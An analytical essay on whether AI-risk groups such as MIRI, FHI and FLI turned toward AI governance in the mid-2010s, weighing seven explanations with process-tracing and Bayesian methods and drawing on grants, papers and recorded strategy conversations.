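# When and why AI-risk strategy turned toward governance in the mid-2010s: what the evidence can show

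## What was the governance turn, and how have people explained it?

In the 2010s a few organisations and funders worked explicitly on the risk that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe. Early in the decade they mostly asked technical and philosophical questions, such as how to give a very capable machine safe goals and how soon anyone could build one. By 2018 one of them, at Oxford, had a programme studying China's AI policy and the relations between AI firms and governments. The governance turn is the supposed shift of attention, money and staff, around the middle of the decade, toward policies, institutions and agreements among the firms and states that build AI. People disagree about when it happened and what caused it, and there may have been no turn at all.

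### The AI-risk groups

The oldest of the groups is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded with two others in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI). In 2005 the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University to study large questions about humanity's prospects; it closed in April 2024. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, which began some years after FHI, also mainly studies threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which began in 2014, organised conferences and gave research grants. Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, made AI safety a focus area in 2016, according to the *Timeline of AI safety*, a year-by-year reference page.

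These groups were linked by staff and funding. The FHI researcher Anders Sandberg recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) that CSER's founding executive director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, had been FHI's administrator. Open Philanthropy eventually became FHI's most important funder. So if two of the groups took up governance in the same year, that is weaker evidence of a general change than it looks, because the same few people may have made a single decision.

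### The small-team picture

SIAI set out to build advanced AI itself. Until 2006, its stated mission was to create a self-improving AI that was "Friendly", Yudkowsky's word for a system whose actions benefit humanity on the whole. Some time after SIAI was founded, Yudkowsky added a note to *The Plan to Singularity* calling much of that earlier plan obsolete. He wrote that starting an AI industry might be unnecessary, and that the timetable now depended on a private research team designing a "seed AI", a first program able to improve itself.

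Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023) quote the reasoning behind this in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*. In Yudkowsky's default scenario, the first self-improving AI would have, at least potentially, nearly absolute physical power over the world. If so, the outcome would depend on the goals of one system, and therefore on the handful of people who write it. A parliament would have little to regulate until very late and no time to react, so the remaining option would be to be the right team or to help it.

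Bill Hibbard disagreed. In *Open Source AI*, a workshop paper from 2007 or later, he asked how anyone would enforce SIAI's strict constraints on AI design without the force of government, and whether SIAI meant its friendly AI to take control of the world before governments could respond. The disagreement over whether politics mattered was largely about how fast AI would advance. Hibbard expected gradual progress up to human-level AI and then perhaps years or decades before any explosive growth, which would leave the public and its representatives time to act.

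How much of the small-team picture survived into the 2010s is uncertain. Burden and colleagues write that SIAI later stopped trying to build or hasten advanced AI and took up the safety problem instead, but they cannot say when. The *Timeline of AI safety* dates the change in its formal mission to 2007. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* gives the aim as lowering the risk of a catastrophe through research, education and conferences. SIAI had apparently dropped its original plan years before the mid-2010s, so a turn at that time cannot have been a turn away from that plan. But the habit of looking to designers rather than to governments could have outlasted it.

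### Strategy and governance

The political scientist Allan Dafoe defines governance in *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance* (2019) as the processes by which people make and carry out decisions, including norms, policies, institutions and laws. His research agenda, *AI Governance* (2018), distinguishes the subject from AI safety, which concerns how to build AI. Governance concerns the institutions and contexts in which people build and use it, including whether the builders have the incentives, time, training and organisational home to build it for everyone's benefit.

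AI strategy is an older and broader label than AI governance. It covers work on how advanced AI might arrive and what to do about it, including work that is not governance. For example, *AI Risk and Opportunity*, a series of posts from the early 2010s, lists options such as forming a Friendly AI team and studying ways to confine an advanced AI, neither of which needs a government.

The newer label, "governance", came in quickly. In June 2017 Wiblin (2017), in *Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists*, pointed readers to careers in "AI policy and strategy", and at a Boston conference that year Dafoe called for research on "AI grand strategy". By 25 January 2018 Dafoe (2018), in *Governing the AI Revolution*, was presenting the research landscape to a Stanford audience under the heading of governance. Both of Dafoe's talks were largely about how AI might affect international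 politics.

Even then, the word "governance" had no fixed scope. Dafoe's agenda, dated 27 August 2018, uses it for the whole field, which it divides into three parts: the technical landscape, AI politics and AI "ideal governance". Three days later, FLI published Creighton's *Governing AI* (2018), an article about the same programme that describes the work as strategy and uses "AI governance" only for the third part. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a later review of the field's vocabulary, still finds a range of terms that differ in emphasis and overlap a good deal in practice.

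The apparent date of the turn depends on which label one searches for. Searching the record for "governance" puts the start around 2017, when the word came into use, while counting everything under "strategy" puts it much earlier but also includes proposals for a Friendly AI team. It is safer to classify documents by what they propose people do than by their headings.

### The main events

| Date | Event |
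| --- | --- |
| January 2014 | Google buys DeepMind, a London AI company |
| Mid-2014 | Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*, on the risks of machines far more capable than people |
| January 2015 | FLI holds a conference on AI in Puerto Rico; Elon Musk makes a large gift for safety research |
| July 2015 | FLI awards its first AI grants, one of them for the Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre (SAIRC), an Oxford-Cambridge centre for policy and strategy |
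| December 2015 | Musk, Sam Altman and others launch OpenAI |
| March 2016 | DeepMind's program AlphaGo beats the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go |
| 2017–2018 | The Governance of AI Program (GovAI) takes shape at FHI, with its exact founding date in dispute |

The histories sometimes disagree on such dates. Sandberg's text puts the Puerto Rico conference in 2015, but one of his photo captions puts it in January 2016. He has CSER starting in 2012, while the *Timeline of AI safety* gives 2013. An error of a year matters here because only about six months separate *Superintelligence* from the Puerto Rico conference, and some of the explanations depend on which event came before which decision.

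### Seven explanations

The explanations overlap, and a person can hold several at once. The argument is mostly over which of them did the work.

One explanation for the governance turn is that, after about 2012, researchers got their best results from neural networks that needed more and more computation. Burden and colleagues estimate that the computation behind leading systems doubled about every two years before 2012 and every 3.4 months afterwards. A chart they reproduce gives slower rates, with a doubling time of 5.7 months until around 2015 and 9.9 months after that. At either set of rates, small teams fall behind, and the likely developers become large firms and perhaps states. Rival firms may also race each other. Dafoe's slides for a machine-learning conference quote DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis, in January 2017, on the danger of a race in which developers cut corners on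 safety. *Advanced AI Governance*, a later literature review, makes the general point that who is likely to develop advanced AI determines whose decisions there are to govern. But this explanation requires people to have noticed the change when it happened, and some knew of a company of this kind early. Hassabis presented at an FHI conference in January 2011, three years before Google bought DeepMind.

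Others credit Bostrom's book. Sandberg recalls that it began in 2009 as a chapter of a different book and outgrew it. Burden and colleagues describe the attention that Bostrom's book and deep learning attracted as a "rallying cry" for talent and funding. Four years after the book's publication, Dafoe's agenda still recommended four of its chapters to newcomers, including one on a lead large enough for its holder to dominate the world and one on worlds with several competing powers. However, an early manuscript circulated at that same January 2011 conference, so Bostrom's colleagues could read a version before the book came out in 2014. If its publication changed minds, it did so mostly among people outside that circle, including donors.

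Another explanation is that more money became available. Sandberg writes that in its early years FHI sometimes had to research less relevant topics to pay the bills, and that its members felt pressed to produce papers other academics would recognise. Funding rose substantially after *Superintelligence*, and generous, unrestricted grants then let FHI expand where its researchers thought they could do most good. On this view, researchers were already interested in governance and lacked only the money to hire people. But donors have their own priorities, so a grant for governance may just reflect someone's earlier decision to favour it.

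Particular people may have mattered more than any of this. Dafoe joined FHI in 2017 to establish GovAI, which according to Sandberg grew into the institute's largest team before it left the university in 2021. In a field of a few dozen people, one appointment can change the direction of work. But someone first had to decide that FHI should have such a programme, and Bostrom, who co-directed it, is the obvious candidate.

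Another explanation is that governments and the public began to pay attention, which gave policy research an audience. Dafoe opens his agenda by observing that leaders of governments and firms were asking for policy guidance while scholars had hardly looked at the subject. Creighton cites the United Arab Emirates, which appointed a minister for AI in 2017, and Germany, where an ethics commission wrote guidelines for automated cars the same year. The *Timeline of AI safety* describes the Obama administration as trying to understand AI safety in 2016. This explanation fits GovAI rather well but fits FLI's 2015 grants badly, because these events came after the grants.

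In FHI's own history, Sandberg gives a reason that comes from the argument about AI risk itself. He writes that it became increasingly clear that a technical solution to AI safety might not be enough, because getting people to develop and deploy AI safely was an entirely separate set of problems. A technical solution could fall short because a hurried competitor ignores the safe design, or because some catastrophes don't require a badly designed machine. Of the four sources of catastrophic risk in Dafoe's agenda, only one is AI that fails to share human values. The others are entrenched totalitarianism, war between great powers, and competition that steadily erodes values. Dafoe even calls the right institutions plausibly close to necessary and sufficient for dealing with these risks. Sandberg doesn't date the change of mind, so it could have led to the programme or become its rationale afterwards.

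Or there was no turn. AI-risk work of every kind grew in these years, and people in a growing field specialise. In Sandberg's telling governance "joined" safety as a focus of FHI, and he mentions nobody who gave up technical work to make room for it. The *Timeline of AI safety* is awkward for anyone who believes in a turn. Its highlights for 2014 do describe a change of direction, but the change is toward technical safety research, and none of its yearly highlights from 2013 to 2018 mentions GovAI. (It is a timeline of safety, so its compilers may have thought governance lay outside their subject.)

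### What "start" can mean

Some of the disagreement over dates comes from people dating different things.

If the governance turn started with the first idea about governing AI, it started very early. The *Timeline of AI safety* lists a 1966 book in which Cecil Maxwell argued that nations would have to hand control to machines or be ruled by nations that had. Hibbard was calling for changes in law and public opinion some forty years later. By this definition, the turn began before any of the AI-risk groups existed, so the first idea cannot explain much about the 2010s.

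The first written programme of work is a better marker, but its date is unclear. The title page of Dafoe's agenda has two dates, July 2017 for the first draft and August 2018 for version 1.0. Sandberg writes that in 2017 the field had "a name, a plan, and a home at FHI", which is true only if the draft counts as a plan. A plan written under the older label of strategy could be earlier still.

The first funding came before Dafoe's plan. FLI made its grants in July 2015, and one of them supported the centre that, according to Creighton, evolved into GovAI.

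Who counts as the first governance staff depends on whether the post itself had to be a governance post. If it did, Dafoe, who arrived in 2017, is the natural choice. But Stuart Armstrong, whom FHI hired in 2011 as a technical safety researcher, was lead author on a paper that modeled how competing AI projects might skimp on safety, which is a governance question. Dafoe cites that paper as a 2013 FHI report, and Sandberg cites it as a 2016 journal article.

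In its most demanding sense, the governance turn is the moment when governance took the largest share of effort. FHI reached that point by headcount, in a year that Sandberg does not give, but the biggest team at one institute can still be a small part of the whole field. Spending on governance can also rise while its share of the total falls. If the groups together spent $1 million out of $10 million on governance one year, and $3 million out of $40 million a few years later, governance spending would have tripled while its share fell from 10% to 7.5%. One person could see a turn toward governance in those accounts, and another a drift away from it.

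## What evidence could tell one explanation from another?

The governance turn, if there was one, happened once, in a handful of organisations, so nobody can observe how many policy researchers there would have been without Bostrom's book. *A p-value for Process Tracing and other N=1 Studies* (2023) describes the same difficulty with countries, where an observer sees only one version of France and has to infer what the other would have been like. Historians and political scientists who want to find the cause of a single event therefore look within it for traces that one cause would have left and another would not, a method called process tracing.

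*Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) defines process tracing as "the systematic examination of diagnostic evidence", which means evidence chosen because it bears on the hypotheses being considered. Collier says a researcher needs to describe particular moments well before explaining how one led to the next. Here that means finding out what each group did and spent in, say, 2013 and 2017 before asking why the two years differ.

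### Hoops and smoking guns

In *Guide to critical thinking, research, data and theory*, Van Evera grades predictions by how certain and how unique they are. A prediction is certain if it must come true when the explanation is true, and unique if no other known explanation makes it.

A hoop test checks for evidence that must exist if an explanation is true, but that could also exist if it is false. An explanation fails the test if the evidence is absent, and gains little support by passing. For example, a murder suspect who was out of town on the day of the murder is innocent, but being in town is only weak evidence of guilt because thousands of other people were there too.

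A smoking-gun test looks for evidence that only one explanation predicts, but that might not turn up even if the explanation is true. A suspect seen holding a smoking gun moments after the shot is very probably guilty, but most murderers are never seen like that, so the lack of such a sighting doesn't clear a suspect. For the governance turn, the evidence could be an email from late 2014 in which a donor offers to pay for policy work after reading *Superintelligence*. Such an email would be hard to explain unless the book mattered. Not finding one would mean little, because people in small groups settle a lot in conversation.

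Van Evera adds the doubly decisive test, which can either confirm an explanation or rule it out, as film from a bank's security camera can show whether a suspect was the robber. The remaining type, the "straw in the wind", gives only weak evidence whether the prediction holds or fails, and Van Evera admits that most predictions are of this type. Ricks and Liu (2018), in *Process-Tracing Research Designs*, likewise warn researchers that most of the evidence they collect will be straws in the wind.

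As Collier points out, which type of test a piece of evidence provides depends partly on what the researcher already believes. Suppose a group's 2014 accounts have no line for policy work. A researcher who thinks the group budgeted for everything it did would conclude that the claim that it worked on policy that year fails a hoop test. The same gap would be only straw-in-the-wind evidence to someone who thinks the group's philosophers wrote about policy on general funds.

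### Evidence as odds

Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, would drop the four types altogether, on the grounds that evidence always confirms by degrees. They use Bayes' rule, the standard rule of probability for revising a belief, in this form:

> posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds compare the probabilities of two explanations before the new evidence comes in. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if one explanation is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the posterior odds, which compare the explanations after the evidence, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. An explanation fails a hoop test when researchers find evidence that would have been almost impossible if the explanation were true. Smoking-gun evidence may be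 improbable under the explanation it supports, but it must be far more improbable under every rival.

Evidence supports an explanation only relative to a rival, so the rival has to be specified. Fairfield and Charman imagine that the police find suspect A's glove at the scene of a murder. The glove is weak evidence against A if the only other suspect is A's bitter ex-spouse, who could have planted it, but strong evidence if the only other suspect is a stranger. Comparing "the book caused the turn" with "the book did not" is a bad test for the same reason, because "the book did not" covers every other explanation, including new money and an influential appointment.

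Fairfield and Charman suggest setting the prior odds by treating the rival explanations as equally probable, which here would give each of the seven about 14%. A researcher can instead report only the likelihood ratios and let readers supply their own prior odds. That seems better here because many readers already have a view on the subject.

### What each explanation leads one to expect

To judge how probable some evidence is under an explanation, we have to assume the explanation is true and ask what would then be unsurprising. The table lists what would be unsurprising under each of the seven explanations.

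| Explanation | Order of events | Who moved first | Reasons people would have given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Costly computation and large firms | Governance work grows after people notice that small teams cannot keep up | People who knew the firms or tracked the cost of computation | Firms or states will build advanced AI, and they may race |
| Bostrom's book | Little change outside FHI's circle before mid-2014, then a rise | Donors and newcomers who had not seen the manuscript | Arguments from the book, often with its title |
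| More money | Hires follow grants; plans are older than the grants if only money was missing, and newer if donors led | Funders | They had wanted to do this earlier and could not afford it, or a funder asked for it |
| Particular people | Work starts when a certain person arrives or takes charge, and later elsewhere | The institute that employed that person | Colleagues name the person, whose interest is older than the job |
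| Attention from governments and the public | Work grows after officials start asking, mostly from 2016 | Groups with contacts in government | Officials want advice and few people can give it |
| The argument about AI risk | Papers saying that technical safety is not enough come before the money and the posts | Researchers, some of them technical | Developers may ignore a safe design, and some catastrophes need no faulty one |
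| No turn | Governance work grows steadily from before 2014, in step with technical work | Nobody in particular | Few describe a change of mind; most describe a growing field dividing its labour |

The order of events is the most useful column, because archived grant dates are more reliable than participants' memories of their reasons. Even so, some rows are hard to separate. If researchers wanted to work on governance and lacked only money, their plans should be older than the grants, but the same is true if the argument about AI risk persuaded them to change direction. The difference would show in what they did before the grants arrived. People fully convinced by the argument might have moved existing staff or funds to governance, while people short of money would have waited.

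The reasons are the weakest column. One person could honestly give most of them in a single conversation.

### AlphaGo and the 2015 centre

Interest in institutions predates AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol in March 2016, which showed how far a well-funded company had come. *And the winners are* (Tegmark, 2015) announced the Future of Life Institute's awards on 1 July 2015, about eight months before the match. The institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* lists the Oxford-Cambridge centre, SAIRC, among the recipients.

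AlphaGo's win therefore cannot have caused the centre's funding. This is a very clear case of a failed hoop test. Van Evera illustrates the general rule by noting that even if asteroid impacts cause extinctions, they cannot explain an extinction that happened without one.

However, the test refutes only a narrow claim. The broader explanation about computation and large firms is still possible, since people could have drawn the same lesson from Google's purchase of DeepMind in January 2014. AlphaGo also remains a possible cause of later growth, including GovAI's beginnings in 2017. It passes the hoop test for that growth, but so does everything else that happened before 2017. To test this explanation further, someone would have to find donors or researchers who gave the match as their reason in 2016, or a group that had no governance plans in February 2016 but had some by that summer.

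An explanation has to fit the date of the decision, which can be well before the announcement. Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute* (2015), a funder's page about Open Philanthropy's contribution, says that FLI issued its call for proposals in the first half of 2015. The call invited applications for centres "focusing on policy and forecasting". So somebody at FLI thought policy deserved a centre before applicants sent in their proposals. An event in late June 2015 would be too late to explain the call, even though it came before the award.

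### One abstract under two explanations

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence* (2015) quotes from the centre's application, in which the applicants promised to study the strategic implications of powerful AI systems and the policy responses that could best reduce the risks. This promise looks like good evidence that they had come to believe in governance.

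Two explanations could account for why the applicants wrote it. In the argument explanation, they wanted a policy centre because they had concluded that a technical solution would not be enough. In the donor-led version of the money explanation, the funders wanted policy work, and applicants with no strong view of their own offered it. The example below starts by treating the two explanations as equally likely, and its probabilities are invented for illustration.

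| Evidence | Probability if the argument led | Probability if donors led | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the argument led, starting from 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The abstract, had FLI invited any work on AI risk | 80% | 20% | 4 | 80% |
| The abstract, given that FLI invited policy centres | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 51% |
| An imagined plan for such a centre, written in 2013 with no funder in sight | 15% | 1% | 15 | 94% |

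If FLI had invited any work on AI risk, applicants without strong views could have proposed many kinds of work, so a promise of policy research would be informative. The likelihood ratio would be 0.80 ÷ 0.20 = 4. Even odds would become 4 to 1, a probability of 80%.

But FLI asked for policy research, and nearly anyone who wanted the money would have promised it, so both explanations predict the abstract. The ratio falls to 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06, and the probability moves from 50% to 51%. The same abstract would have been more surprising if FLI had not asked for policy research.

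The imagined plan from 2013, although improbable under either explanation, would be much stronger evidence, because researchers who believed in governance might have written one, while researchers who were waiting to hear what donors wanted almost certainly would not have.

Strictly, the calculation should also include the call for proposals. If FLI was twice as likely to ask for policy centres if donors led, the call alone lowers the probability of the argument explanation from 50% to about 33%. The abstract then raises it only to about 35%.

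Statements about causes need the same treatment. Fairfield and Charman advise treating the fact that a source made a statement as the evidence, and asking how likely the source was to make it under each explanation. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) says that FHI's growth "follows" Bostrom's bestselling book. A press office announcing a grant to a bestselling author would probably mention the book whatever had caused the grant. In the Oxford Martin School's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence*, Bostrom credits Musk with deciding to do something about the future of AI. A grateful recipient would probably say that under any of the seven explanations.

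Fairfield and Charman measure the strength of evidence in decibels, adding 10 for each tenfold increase in the likelihood ratio. They suggest about 30 decibels, or 1,000 to 1, for decisive evidence. The ratio of 4 in the table is only 6 decibels. Fairfield and Charman also concede that assigning probabilities to documents and interviews involves a good deal of arbitrariness.

López, Bowers and Gajardo Cooper (2026), in *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis*, show how much damage this can do. They imagine a researcher with twelve observations about the collapse of a democracy, nine of which favour one hypothesis and three its rival. One of the nine is an incriminating secret memo. The researcher gives the memo a ratio of 50 and every other observation a ratio of 5 in favour of the hypothesis it supports, and ends with odds of 156,250 to 1. A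 colleague with the same observations who uses 2 for the memo and 1.5 for the others gets about 15 to 1.

Their remedy is to count the observations on each side and ignore how strong each one is. The first hypothesis then means that more than half of all the evidence a researcher could have found would favour it, and the rival means that at most half would favour the first. Averaging over every proportion that each hypothesis allows, a count of nine to three for the first hypothesis gives odds of about 21 to 1 in its favour. Giving the rival its most favourable proportion, exactly half, lowers the odds to about 2.7 to 1. These figures are more cautious, but the calculation treats the observations as independent, and the AI-risk groups' records mostly are not.

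Likelihood ratios are probably most useful for finding out where two people disagree about the governance turn. If one thinks the abstract is strong evidence and the other thinks it is worthless, they may differ only about what FLI had asked for, which they can look up.

### Causes that came close together

Most of the events that could have caused the turn fall within about two years, from Google's purchase of DeepMind to AlphaGo's match.

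The delay before a decision shows up in a record can easily be longer than the gaps between these events. Suppose an institute hired its first governance researcher in January 2017, and such hires come six months to three years after the decision. Then the cause acted between January 2014 and July 2016, and any of these events could be it. Dates can rule out a late event as the cause of an early decision, as with AlphaGo and the centre, but they seldom show which of the earlier events was the cause. That takes drafts, emails and calls for proposals that can be dated to the month.

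### Few groups, with shared staff and funders

Ricks and Liu mention controlled comparison as an alternative to imagining what would have happened otherwise. Separating the effect of the book from that of the money would require several groups whose members read *Superintelligence* but received no new funds, and several that received funds but ignored the book. But there were only about five main AI-risk groups, and they were closely tied. SAIRC alone connected four of them. FHI and CSER received the grant, FLI awarded it, and Open Philanthropy paid for part of the programme. The smaller projects had similar ties. AI Impacts, a small research project on the future of AI, received $8,700 from FHI and $49,310 from FLI in the same summer (Grace 2015, *New funding for AI Impacts*).

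With ties this close, it is easy to count one decision several times. The University of Oxford, the Oxford Martin School and CSER each published an announcement of the SAIRC grant, and anyone who has read one already expects the others to exist and to say much the same. Fairfield and Charman's rule is to judge each new piece of evidence in the light of the evidence already counted. By that rule, the second and third announcements have ratios close to 1. If the first favours some explanation by 4 to 1, the total stays near 4 to 1, whereas treating all three as independent observations of that strength would give 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1.

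### Causes that needed each other

Musk endorsed *Superintelligence*, and his money helped pay for FLI's grants. If the book persuaded him to give, and there would have been no centre without his gift, then the book and the money were both necessary, and it would make no sense to ask which contributed more.

Zaks (2017), in *Relationships Among Rivals (RAR)*, argues that explanations which exclude each other are "exceedingly rare" in social science, and offers separate guidelines for rivals that can be true together. Bennett, Charman and Fairfield (2021), in *Understanding Bayesianism*, reply that the ordinary rules of probability are enough if researchers word their hypotheses with care. "The book mattered" is too vague to test. It has to become part of a set of which only one member can be true, for example:

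- Money was enough. FHI would have opened a policy centre with any large unrestricted grant, even if Bostrom had never published the book.
- The book was enough. It would have moved existing staff and funds into governance without any new donor.
- The centre needed both the book and the money.
- The book and the money each made the centre more likely, and neither was necessary.

A large unrestricted grant to FHI before 2014 that led to no governance work would count heavily against the claim that money was enough. New governance posts created in late 2014 with existing funds would favour the claim that the book was enough.

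Bennett and colleagues seem right about the logic, but careful wording does not add evidence. Leaving aside the possibility that there was no turn, the table lists six candidate causes. That allows 63 combinations of one or more causes, even before anyone specifies how they interact. Bennett and colleagues advise starting with simple hypotheses and adding complicated ones only if the evidence suggests they would explain much more. But with so few groups to study, researchers could end up keeping a one-cause explanation only because the record is too thin to show that a second cause was needed.

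## Was the turn already under way in the strategy writing of 2014?

People worried about AI risk were writing about governments, arms races and treaties well before 2015. Anyone who thinks the governance turn had begun by 2014, or that there never was one, can cite this writing as evidence. How strong the evidence is depends on what the writers were doing. Arguing that rival projects will skimp on safety is analysis of governance, while asking somebody to study how to prevent that is a proposal for work on it. A group can do both for years without committing anyone's time or money.

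If the turn had already begun, at least one of the AI-risk groups should have given governance a larger place in its plans, budget or staffing than before. If governance had always been a minor strand, it should appear throughout these years as an item in longer lists, with nobody assigned to it. If the groups were dividing the labour, one of them should have handed strategy over to another that then took it on.

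### Questions about governments in 2012

Luke Muehlhauser took charge of MIRI in late 2011. In MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013), he recalled that the plan he inherited put outreach second to research on "creating a positive singularity", meaning a good outcome from superintelligent machines. In *So You Want to Save the World*, a post from about the time he took charge, he wrote that saving the world was a job for mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers.

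He was curious about politics all the same. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI risk & opportunity*, posted 25 questions about AI strategy on 1 April 2012, in no particular order. Four of the *AI Risk & Opportunity* questions concern governments or rivalry:

- What could reduce the risk of an AI arms race?
- How should safety researchers deal with governments and corporations, and did Eric Drexler's dealings with the US government over nanotechnology hold any lessons?
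- How hard would it be to stabilise the world so that people could work on Friendly AI slowly?
- Which problems are safe to discuss at all? (One of his examples was strategic questions involving government intervention.)

That is 16% of the list, or slightly more if you also count a question about which technologies to speed up. Other questions concern a small team building Friendly AI, such as how to be sure the team would be altruistic and how much it should spend on security.

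If Muehlhauser suspected that talking publicly about government intervention was dangerous, he and his colleagues may have kept some of their thinking private. A public document that leaves governments out would then be weaker evidence that its writers were not thinking about them.

### MIRI's turn toward mathematics

MIRI changed direction in these years, but toward technical research rather than governance. MIRI (2013) announced that it would do less public outreach and focus its research on the mathematics of Friendly AI. The announcement followed dozens of hours of planning between January and March 2013, with advice from more than 20 outsiders.

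The announcement divides MIRI's research into three kinds. Expository research explains existing ideas. Strategic research studies how technologies will develop and which interventions look promising, so any work on governance would have belonged there. Friendly AI research concerns how to design a self-improving system with humane values.

MIRI still thought good strategic research was valuable, and it expected one staff researcher, Carl Shulman, to spend nearly all of 2013 on it. But strategy would get only a minority of the research budget, for reasons unrelated to whether governments matter. Few people knew enough to do strategic research well, and most of the existing analysis had never been clearly written up. MIRI also thought it had an advantage in Friendly AI theory, and mathematicians could work on a well-defined problem without sharing MIRI's assumptions about the future. The Fields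 medallist Timothy Gowers commented on one draft result within hours of MIRI posting it.

The announcement is a useful standard of comparison because it sets out a change of direction explicitly. MIRI said what it would do less of and more of, gave its reasons, said who would work on what, and put the cost of its workshops at about $5,000 each. Eight months later, MIRI called this "our big strategic shift".

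### A model of a race

"Racing to the Precipice", by Stuart Armstrong and Nick Bostrom of FHI and Shulman of MIRI, is the most exact analysis of competition from these years. In its model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a given capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams.

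Suppose there are two teams, each knows how capable the other is, and one leads by an amount Δ. To overtake a leader that has chosen safety *s*, the follower must set its own safety just below *s* − Δ, so overtaking is worth about *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. Comparing the two, the follower stays behind as long as

> *s* ≤ Δ / *e*

and the leader takes as many precautions as that allows. With a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity (*e* = 1), the leader chooses *s* = 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls by half, the leader can afford *s* = 0.4 and the chance of disaster drops to 60%. Once *e* is 0.2 or lower, the leader can take every precaution. In the general model extra teams can also increase the danger, and so, more surprisingly, can better information about everyone's capabilities.

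This is clearly analysis of governance. It gives a reason to want fewer rivals and less enmity between them, and achieving that is a task for diplomats, regulators or the firms themselves. But it doesn't show that anyone had decided to employ people to work on it.

Dafoe dates this paper to 2013, and Sandberg dates it to 2016. In MIRI's *2013 in review strategic and expository research* (2014), Muehlhauser listed it among papers that journals were still considering. A historian who relied on journal dates would place the argument after the SAIRC grant, although it came about two years before the grant. MIRI counted the paper in its own 2013 output although the lead author worked at FHI, so anyone adding up the groups' papers could easily count it twice.

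### Would governments listen?

On 27 October 2013 Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky met three friendly critics to argue about MIRI's strategy. One was Holden Karnofsky, co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell and later of Open Philanthropy. The others were Jacob Steinhardt, a computer science student at Stanford, and Dario Amodei, then a biophysicist there and later a founder of the AI company Anthropic.

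In the transcript that MIRI (2014) released, Muehlhauser says he switched from favouring strategy research to technical research at the beginning of 2013. He thought nobody else would do the technical work, and he expected to learn some strategically important facts only by trying to design safe systems. He also said that other groups, including FHI, were now doing the strategy work, community-building and rationality training that had occupied MIRI for most of its history.

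Late in the meeting, Karnofsky said he thought Friendly AI was too big a problem for MIRI's team and needed to become an academic field, like string theory. Yudkowsky said he would be keener on that if he could picture a world where everyone knew how to build a Friendly AI but, five years earlier, nobody had known how to build any kind of human-level AI. Karnofsky answered that people had sometimes agreed to hold off on a dangerous technology until everyone was ready, often with a government taking control of it. Yudkowsky moved on without disputing the point.

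They also disagreed about whether politicians would pay attention. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard had got Albert Einstein to send President Roosevelt a letter about nuclear chain reactions, and Roosevelt acted on it. Yudkowsky thought that "totally wouldn't happen nowadays". Amodei replied that the geneticist George Church had won $100 million from President Obama. Yudkowsky then ranked dangers by how easily people could understand them, from asteroids through global warming, engineered viruses and nanotechnology to AI, and put the limit of governments' understanding somewhere between engineered viruses and nanotechnology. Karnofsky strongly disagreed, arguing that once somebody says a technology has military implications, it isn't that hard to get powerful people to support caution. The disagreement is unresolved in the summary that MIRI (2014) published, where Karnofsky and Amodei thought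 it relatively easy to rally people behind safety and Yudkowsky thought it hard.

These are fairly good arguments about governance. But even Karnofsky, who was optimistic about governments, did not suggest that MIRI or anyone else should work on them. He said the best path was to convince AI researchers like those in Steinhardt's field that the danger was real, and then get them to be careful and to work on the problem.

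In MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky*, held on 16 January 2014, Yudkowsky repeats that a modern Einstein's letter would not reach Obama. Karnofsky answers that society has become better at noticing strange threats because more people have the money and freedom to think about them. He also says that there is not nearly enough funding for existential risks and that his organisation will probably do something about them. Neither man goes on to propose research on how governments should handle AI.

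Five days later Muehlhauser talked strategy with Steinhardt. MIRI (2014) listed the topics as research communication style, the difficulty of explaining unfamiliar ideas, directions for Friendly AI research, and a kind of uncertainty that is hard to express as probabilities. But its transcript also contains the most specific policy idea in any of these conversations. Steinhardt had mentioned officials who considered possible malicious uses of a technology when funding research. Muehlhauser suggested pressing the National Science Foundation, which funds much American academic research, to stop supporting work with a high probability of creating a national security risk within ten years. Steinhardt remarked that the military research agency DARPA already cared a lot about such risks, and Muehlhauser moved on to technical problems.

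None of these three conversations should be coded as a governance document, even though a keyword search would find governments in two and a policy proposal in the third. They show that by early 2014 MIRI's leaders, and the man who would later run the field's largest funder, had already thought about governance and had arguments ready, so *Superintelligence* did not introduce them to it.

### Handing questions to other people

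In his review of 2013, published in February 2014, Muehlhauser decided that MIRI should stop running large strategic projects itself. It would instead write up what its people already knew and describe open questions for others to study. He had found new evidence about the long-term future hard to get. He wrote that humanity might need ten PhD theses to get a 2:1 update on one important strategic variable, or a likelihood ratio of 2 in the terms of process tracing. He thought one of MIRI's own attempts, a 2013 blog post on how well policy-makers would handle human-level AI, had made only a small step toward testing MIRI's assumptions.

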